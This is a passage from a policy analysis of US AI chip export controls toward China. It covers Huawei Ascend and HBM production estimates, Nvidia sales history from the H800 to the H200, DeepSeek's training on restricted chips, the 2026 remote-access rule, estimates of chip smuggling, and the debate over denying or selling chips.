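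A chip shortage would not necessarily stop such companies. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and later entrants can copy published methods. Still, the comparison suggests a company can stay fairly close behind with far fewer chips. Many Chinese developers also use chips abroad, so the United States would have to cut off that access as well as direct sales.

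A chip shortage could also affect whether a company publishes its models. A company that can't serve many customers itself loses less by letting others run its model, and may gain a reputation and outside developers. But it may also want to keep its best model exclusive so it can charge more and pay for scarce chips. Interconnects likewise predicts that the long-term course of open models will depend more on economics than on technical ability.

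If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the models already published would keep working but fall another month behind every month. American companies could replace some of the missing releases. Without any Chinese models, Ergo would have been the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison on December 3, and users would have been about six months behind instead of three. That assumes Amazon would have published Ergo without Chinese competition. Other countries would also then rely on American companies for new open-weight models, and the US government could pressure those companies to stop publishing.

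## Supply estimates: the alternatives to Nvidia and to US-controlled chips

A country that has downloaded a model still needs chips to run it. Google, Amazon and AMD offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but US export law covers those too. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, design chips that the US government can't keep from Chinese buyers, but they have trouble making enough of them.

### Leaving Nvidia's software behind

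Nvidia keeps its customers partly through CUDA, the software platform that most AI programs use to run on its chips. Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and that description is fairly easy to move to another make of chip. Most of the work of switching chips is in the kernels, short programs that carry out steps such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. Engineers tune each kernel to the memory and arithmetic units of one kind of chip, so a new kind needs new kernels, and poor software can waste most of the hardware's capacity. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

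The largest AI companies can afford this work. DeepMind did its early research in Torch, software that ran on Nvidia GPUs, and in 2016 switched to Google's TensorFlow, which also runs on Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind now trains Gemini on TPUs. Anthropic is a better test because it chose among other companies' chips. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, and that month Amazon opened a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for it. It kept using Nvidia chips, including the H200s it leased from SpaceX. Also in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, and The Information reported in October 2026 that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips too.

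Large companies have more to gain from switching chips because rewriting software is a fixed cost. Suppose a switch takes 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, and the other chip is 20% cheaper to use. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves $2 billion by spending $200 million on the switch. A company that spends $10 million a year saves only $2 million but faces the same $200 million cost.

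This competition threatens Nvidia's profits but barely weakens the US government's control, because the same export rules apply. The American designs also compete for the same parts, so a TPU often uses memory that would otherwise have gone into an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in each of the next two years, which leaves a larger share for its competitors after 2026.

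Chinese companies can also rewrite software, and they have a stronger reason to. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, DeepSeek later optimised V4, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Alibaba and Tencent were offering the model within hours. Epoch AI thinks CANN is still years behind CUDA, but expects it to improve as more Chinese developers use it and report bugs.

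### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend chips need processor dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the dies. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker, is China's main hope for domestic HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if it had HBM for every die. But they expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

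Epoch AI therefore bases its 2026 estimate on memory supply, looking at how much memory Huawei can get from each source and which chip it fits. In the last column below, each 950 counts as half an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8 of one, which reproduces Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
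| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR to work around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip specialises in processing prompts, a stage in which it handles many tokens at once and slow memory is less of a problem. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating replies.

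Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is 3.8% of that, because it makes a quarter as many chips and each does about a seventh as much arithmetic. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them speculative. However, the 80,000 chips made with newly smuggled memory add less than 5% to the total.

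For inference, memory speed is often a fairer measure than arithmetic speed. The 950PR reads 1.6 trillion bytes a second, the 910C about twice that, and the 950DT 4 trillion. Multiplying these speeds by the chip counts gives Huawei between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total, which is larger than its share by arithmetic speed but still small.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing output, so total Chinese output would be nearly 5% of Nvidia's. Google, Amazon and AMD use much of the HBM that Nvidia doesn't. If all the world's HBM supported as much computation per gigabyte as Nvidia's does, Chinese output would be only about 2.5% of the world total. That figure is rough, but it shows that a comparison with Nvidia alone overstates China's relative output.

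### What Chinese memory alone would support

The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The calculation has four steps:

1. CXMT starts 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. These are SemiAnalysis's figures. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much.
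2. Only some of the wafers become working HBM, and it takes five months to get from a wafer to a finished chip.
3. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers claim more.
4. Dividing the memory by the amount each chip needs gives the number of chips, and multiplying by each chip's performance gives computing power.

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about half a percent of Nvidia's. By 2028 Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that the reason for the gap changes.

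| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computation per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Both multiplied | About 200× | About 100× |

Even if Huawei had as much memory as Nvidia in 2028, it would have only a ninth of Nvidia's computing power. The gap in memory speed is smaller, at 32-fold.

Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

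### Why each chip is three to four years behind

The 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024.

The main cause is that export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

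Huawei can make up for some of this with larger dies, but defects make those expensive. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, 70% of which come out working. If defects are equally common everywhere on a wafer, the share of working dies with an area of A square millimetres is

0.7^(A ÷ 137).

That is 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665. These are roughly the die sizes of the 950 and the older 910C, and the difference in percentages probably explains why Huawei made its newer chip smaller and, by its specifications, less powerful.

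Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one processor die on another. Huawei aims to use it to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. It is starting with phone chips because large dies are much harder to stack than small ones. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work, even before bonding failures. The first Ascend AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Reports suggest Nvidia will stack denser dies in 2028.

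### How the forecasts for 2026 have held up

There is no final count of Huawei's chips for 2026 yet, but Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. These figures are enough to test two forecasts from 2025.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more memory, but its output probably almost doubled from about 800,000. They had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but some of it lasted into 2026. They had also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference, and Huawei designed its best-selling chip around it. Their forecast for Chinese HBM looks more accurate. They expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates enough for 240,000, although with less memory per chip. This agreement is weaker evidence than it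 seems, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, where Patel works.

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used a simpler method that didn't model memory. McGuire took chip counts from public reports, assumed some growth, and multiplied the totals by the chip performance in each company's published roadmap. The median case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026. The high case, meant to be generous, doubled both numbers. It turned out to be right for 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 falls halfway between the two cases.

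| Forecast or estimate | Ascend chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, without foreign HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 1 million | Under 3% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

So analysts underestimated how many chips Huawei could make but were about right on its share of computing power, because an error of half a million weak chips is small compared with Nvidia's total.

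The newest evidence suggests that Epoch AI may have been too optimistic about Chinese HBM. As late as November 25, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Either Huawei will make fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimated, or more of the chips' memory is foreign.

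### Evidence that China is catching up

Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, Tom's Hardware reports. This offers a rough check on Epoch AI's production estimates of 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs. At the start of the year a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan and a 910C about 90,000, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of a Reuters report. At those prices, the chips would bring in about $12.5 billion. The 950DT, due only in the fourth quarter, would add little to 2026 sales.

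AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch AI's headline figure of a 17.5-fold performance gap in 2027 matches Rubin's speed on 4-bit numbers divided by the 950's. Huawei's roadmap doubles performance with each generation, so the gap would shrink to about ninefold once the 960 is on sale. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei any more memory, and it admitted at the event where it announced the launch that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

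CXMT has grown even faster. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at 269 billion yuan, or about $40 billion. It is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) points out that these profits give it more money to expand into HBM. But the same shortage makes ordinary memory very profitable, and CXMT gives up some of those sales with every wafer it uses for HBM, most of which fails. The Chinese government may therefore have to push it to make HBM.

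Huawei's greatest strength is linking many weak chips into one large system. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will join 8,192. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) describes a successor that Huawei designed for models with up to ten trillion parameters. Large systems suit mixture-of-experts models because an operator can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds fewer.

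Linking chips has drawbacks. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with any other at full speed. In a SuperPoD, messages between distant chips pass through several layers of shared switches, so engineers have to keep most traffic between nearby chips. CloudMatrix also draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, though McGuire says China has plenty of electricity.

On paper, an Atlas 950 SuperPoD equals about 4,100 H100s. If it ran as efficiently as they do, it could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 40 days. That is enough for a few important projects, but chip production still limits how many SuperPoDs Huawei can build. All the Ascends it makes in 2026 would fill only about 180.

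### A large share of a small market

Morgan Stanley projects that China's AI chip market will reach $67 billion in 2030 and that domestic suppliers will meet 86% of demand. These projections and Epoch AI's estimates could both be right, although they seem incompatible.

Suppose Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power if they could get them, but Chinese factories can make only 10, and US controls and Chinese rules together let in only 1.6. Domestic suppliers would then have 86% of the market, but buyers would get less than 12% of what they wanted. Tighter controls would raise the domestic share, to 100% if they stopped all imports, while leaving buyers with even less.

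Something like this has happened already. Bernstein analysts cited by Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66% in 2024. In spring 2026 Jensen Huang said it had fallen to zero, though Nvidia later made some licensed sales. Huawei became the market leader mainly because Nvidia, its strongest competitor, had gone.

Chinese chipmakers would earn about $58 billion in 2030, which is 86% of $67 billion. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 would bring in roughly $236 billion at $40,000 each, Epoch AI's approximate price for a B300. Chinese chipmakers' revenue in 2030 would therefore be about a quarter of Nvidia's in 2026. That would make a large and profitable industry able to pay for its own research, but it would not supply China with as much computing power as American companies have.

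### Shortages and price rises in autumn 2026

Chinese chips became more expensive in 2026. In September, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) linked the increases to the cost of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Wallstreetcn's summary adds that the price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 since the start of the year. It also reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, had diverted GPUs meant for its own use to ByteDance.

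These increases weaken the argument that Chinese chips offer good value. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumed, the 950DT offered as much memory speed per dollar as a B300 and about 30% as much arithmetic per dollar. At $37,255, it offers roughly half as much memory speed per dollar as a B300 and 16% as much arithmetic, unless the B300's price has risen too.

The markups Chinese chipmakers pay and the low yields CXMT accepts suggest that the shortage is worse in China than elsewhere. Higher prices alone would not prove this, since memory became more expensive everywhere and rents for Nvidia chips rose too. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. In October CXMT decided to start making HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, although only 20%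 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation.

### What would overturn the estimates

The estimates are most sensitive to how soon CXMT can make good HBM in quantity. At a yield of 70% instead of 25%, the same wafers would produce 2.8 times as much usable memory. Epoch AI already expects yields to improve by 2028, so its estimate for that year would rise by less. It also assumes that CXMT reaches each wafer target only at the end of the year and that finished chips follow five months later. These assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

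Mistakes of this size would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei had four times as much Chinese HBM in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, it would make only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. To reach 11%, it would have to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, worth more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Legal imports on that scale would have the same effect, so a US decision to relax the controls on HBM would help Huawei more than any likely improvement at CXMT.

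Better chipmaking tools could change these estimates more, because they affect both how many chips China can make and how well each one performs. China can already buy many of the machines that bond dies together, which US controls mostly don't cover. It has more trouble getting the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections between layers, which it needs for taller stacks and better yields. Access to the most advanced lithography machines would matter most, since SMIC could then close the gap in transistor density. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to develop its own machines of this kind before 2030.

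SMIC's plans show how much chip supply could grow if memory stopped being the bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 a month by 2030, up from the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimated it could make at the end of 2025. But a SMIC wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, so any breakthrough would be slow to reach customers.

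The clearest sign that the estimates are wrong would be independent teardowns showing that hundreds of thousands of Ascends contain Chinese HBM. Prices for Ascends and smuggled HBM would probably fall at about the same time.

Better software could also make the estimates matter less, even if they are correct. If new methods worked with slower memory, Huawei could build many more chips like the 950PR, with ordinary memory that CXMT already makes in bulk. Epoch AI notes that the same methods would also help Nvidia, so China would gain mainly in uses that need only a fixed amount of computing power.

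## Case evidence: what restricting chips did to China, 2022 to 2026

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times since 2022, creating a rough natural experiment. At different times, Chinese companies could legally buy slightly weakened Nvidia chips, much weaker ones, almost none, or strong ones that their own government mostly kept out. If those chips are as important as US policymakers assumed when they imposed the controls, these changes should have affected China's AI models and what Chinese buyers would pay for chips.

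### From the H800 to the halt in sales

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but whose links to other chips were less than half as fast. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of link speed, and the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

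| Period | Best Nvidia data-center chip China could legally import | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 5,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,800 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,400 |
| April to July 2025 | No comparable chip | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,400 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 |

In the first year of the controls, China could still buy a chip with three times the total processing performance (TPP) of the one it had been using. The controls did not seriously restrict processing performance until October 2023. Even then, Nvidia's H20 had fast memory, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China.

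In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. The government relented in July, and in August it agreed with Nvidia to take 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

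President Trump's offer of the H200 that December was far more generous, since the H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The article also quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, predicting that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Conditions in the Federal Register cap a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters also have to show that the sales won't take factory capacity away from American customers.

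The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but the Chinese government let in few of the chips. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because it had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Two unnamed people gave the 600,000 figure, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Either the chips had piled up over several quarters or the figure is too high.

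On November 17 Nvidia announced a halt to Hopper shipments without saying why. Its chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to giving a reason when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls that day, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. The US government had released its new rule on remote access the day before. Political pressure in Washington probably played a part, but Nvidia also had little reason to send more chips with so many stuck in Hong Kong.

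### DeepSeek as the test case

Both supporters and critics of the controls cite DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report describes training it on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. That comes to

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek's own report says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which at $30,000 each would be about $61 million before servers and buildings. Newspapers around the world nonetheless repeated the $5.6 million as the price of building a leading AI model. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around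 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, including H20s. If so, V3's final run used about 4% of them for two months.

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the computing power they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. Liang said this before V3 made DeepSeek famous, and he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

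V3 shows how a company can work around one particular restriction, in this case the H800's slow links. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data so that the rest stayed busy. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Giving up those units was a real loss, but a small one compared with not having the chip.

Critics of the controls point out that China produced DeepSeek's V3, a model close to the best in the world, on weakened chips that the United States had deliberately allowed it to buy. ChinaTalk replies that V3 revealed a flaw in how the limits were drawn, not in the policy itself. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, Chinese companies had stockpiled it by the time the rule changed, and hardware controls usually take one to two years to have their full effect.

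ChinaTalk is right about V3 itself. The model shows that slow links between chips don't prevent good training, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a chip shortage, because DeepSeek had enough chips to train it.

ChinaTalk is wrong to treat DeepSeek's efficiency as a Chinese advantage. It calculates that a country with a fifteenth of its rival's hardware but 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. The efficiency figure is based on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 being about 27 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1, but a price gap doesn't measure a difference in computation. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on 15 times as many chips.

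### What later Chinese models add

Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than we would expect from a chip shortage alone. If the computation needed to match a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would take 2.1 years to match it. The measured lag of Chinese models in 2026 was three to eight months.

Skill and concentration probably explain part of the difference, since Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation estimated for GPT-5. Chinese developers can also learn from published methods and from other companies' models. But the shortage may also have been less severe than the rules implied. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers of open-weight models use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose data-center versions the United States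 has never licensed for China. If this is right, the success of these models doesn't show what China could do with only the chips it was supposed to have.

There is less evidence on Chinese chips. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but later succeeded in running V4 on them. This fits a pattern in which Chinese chips become good enough for inference well before they are good enough to train the best models.

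### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip could often rent one in another country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls in this way. The rule requires a licence to supply data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

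Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to the combined total of linked data centers, meaning sites that share their work as a single system. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies later comes under the rule too, even if its owner bought the chips for something else. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The bureau also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. (The same rule requires new licences for exports to five countries.)

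A limit of 760 H100s is tight for training. Repeating V3's final run on that many chips would take about five months, and training Kimi K2.5 would take more than seven. No company could stay near the frontier at that pace. The limit is looser for inference, since 760 chips can serve about 195,000 people at 3,900 chips per million chat users. If the computation needed per user falls threefold each year, the same chips could serve 585,000 people a year later. A threshold fixed in TPP therefore allows more AI every year unless officials lower it.

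The rule has already had some effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects. However, the controls don't stop Chinese companies from building data centers in the United States and using them from abroad.

### How many restricted chips reached China

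Patel and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The figure excludes chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20, and appears to be cumulative rather than annual.

How much computing power those gigawatts represent depends on the chips' efficiency. If all the diverted Nvidia chips were H100s, each using 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million. If they were as efficient as the world's average stock in January 2026, they would do the work of up to 2.3 million H100s. Either way, they have given China more computing power than the whole 2026 output of Huawei, its leading chipmaker, which is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s.

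The estimate comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. Outsiders can check only the part based on public trade data. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The figures also include general-purpose servers, which need no licence. But some shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is hard to explain unless they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

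At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips, which would draw roughly 0.3 gigawatts if they were H100s and somewhat more if newer. The public data for 2026 therefore support perhaps a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. Some of the servers could contain licensed H200s, which are also made in Taiwan. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate depends on earlier years and on sources SemiAnalysis keeps private.

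Jensen Huang acknowledged chip smuggling on December 3, reversing Nvidia's long-standing position, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang denied Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he described new technology for locating chips after sale. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls the answers evasive and considers the number of diverted chips the most important unknown.

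### What Chinese buyers paid and what Beijing refused

Prices are another way to check whether China still needs the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly two to two and a half times the average value of the servers in SemiAnalysis's trade data. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Both prices come from one Reuters source, so they are only a rough guide.

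The H200 price had tripled in a year, but US controls were not the main cause. Rents for the same chip outside China had risen about 160% since January, and Washington was licensing H200 sales at the time. The premium on an H200 inside China in October reflected Beijing's import policy at least as much as Washington's export policy. The Blackwell premium is better evidence of the US controls' effect, because those chips could not legally enter China.

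Companies that pay such prices, or rent chips abroad when they could use Chinese ones at home, evidently don't consider the Chinese chips adequate for everything. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the controls, worth more than $35 billion in total at list price. Orders can fall through, but these show that Chinese companies still want even modest American chips.

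The Chinese government seems willing to give up a lot of computing power to make its companies buy Chinese chips. If the reported number is right, the H200s it held up in Hong Kong during a shortage could do about two-thirds as much computation as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Holding them up fits a policy of putting independence first, but there are other explanations. Beijing may have lost less by refusing the H200s than it appears, because restricted chips were arriving anyway, or it may have hoped to bargain for Blackwells.

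Beijing's refusal was also selective. In July, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing seems to be reserving American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and using inference to guarantee Huawei and its competitors a market. This policy gets easier to sustain as inference needs less computation, because the limited supply of Chinese chips can then cover more of the country's needs.

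### Why the record settles so little

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, and comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't isolate their effect. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months later and demand for AI chips soared everywhere, so Chinese companies would have behaved very differently in 2023 even without the controls.

Comparing China with other countries also doesn't show how it would have done with free access to chips. France and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, but they have far fewer AI engineers and much smaller home markets than China. They have not matched China's models, which suggests that chips alone are not enough.

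The policies also changed too quickly for their full effects to be seen. If controls take one to two years to have their full effect, the three-month block on the H20 in 2025 was too short to reveal much. H200 sales were possible for about ten months, and Beijing obstructed them for much of that time. Stockpiling makes the effects even harder to measure, since companies bought chips ahead of each expected restriction and used them after it took effect.

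The controls' effect on China's chip supply is easier to estimate than their effect on its models. Nvidia said China accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue before the October 2023 controls. A fifth of Nvidia's expected 2026 output would equal about 4.6 million H100s, five times Huawei's production and at least twice the estimated total of diverted chips. China might not have kept that share in a worldwide shortage, but without the controls its companies would very probably have had much more computing power. It is a matter of judgement whether they would have built better models, served more people or simply worked less hard on efficiency.

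### Deny, sell or rent

In a guest post for ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala uses the H20 to argue for denying China chips. The H20 produces up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100 in some kinds of inference, so export rules based on arithmetic speed let China buy what reasoning models and agents need. Delay makes the mistake worse because chips remain useful for inference long after they are too slow for training, so an H20 sold in 2024 can still serve customers in 2028. Somala therefore wanted the United States to act before inference became the main use of computing power.

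The growth of agents since then has strengthened this argument. But it depends on denying China chips for years, and so far the restrictions have been neither tight nor lasting. Congress may make them last longer. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Restricting sales also protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, though Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it would protect them anyway.

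Nvidia argues for selling chips to China. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia reasons that Chinese engineers who build on its chips and CUDA software keep that platform the world standard, and that their purchases fund American research instead of Huawei's. Washington can also threaten later to cut off a customer who depends on the chips. Nvidia profits from this policy, but its argument about software is sound as far as it goes, since Chinese developers improve Huawei's CANN mainly when they have to use it.

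Selling chips to China can make it dependent only if it is willing to buy them. Beijing turned away most of the H200s, and it had seen Washington allow the H20, block it and allow it again within a year. Because the US might stop sales at any time, China has a strong reason to prepare to do without American chips. American officials add to that reason when they speak openly of making China dependent. In a shortage, each chip sold to China is also one that an American company or an ally can't have, which is presumably why the H200 policy limited volume.

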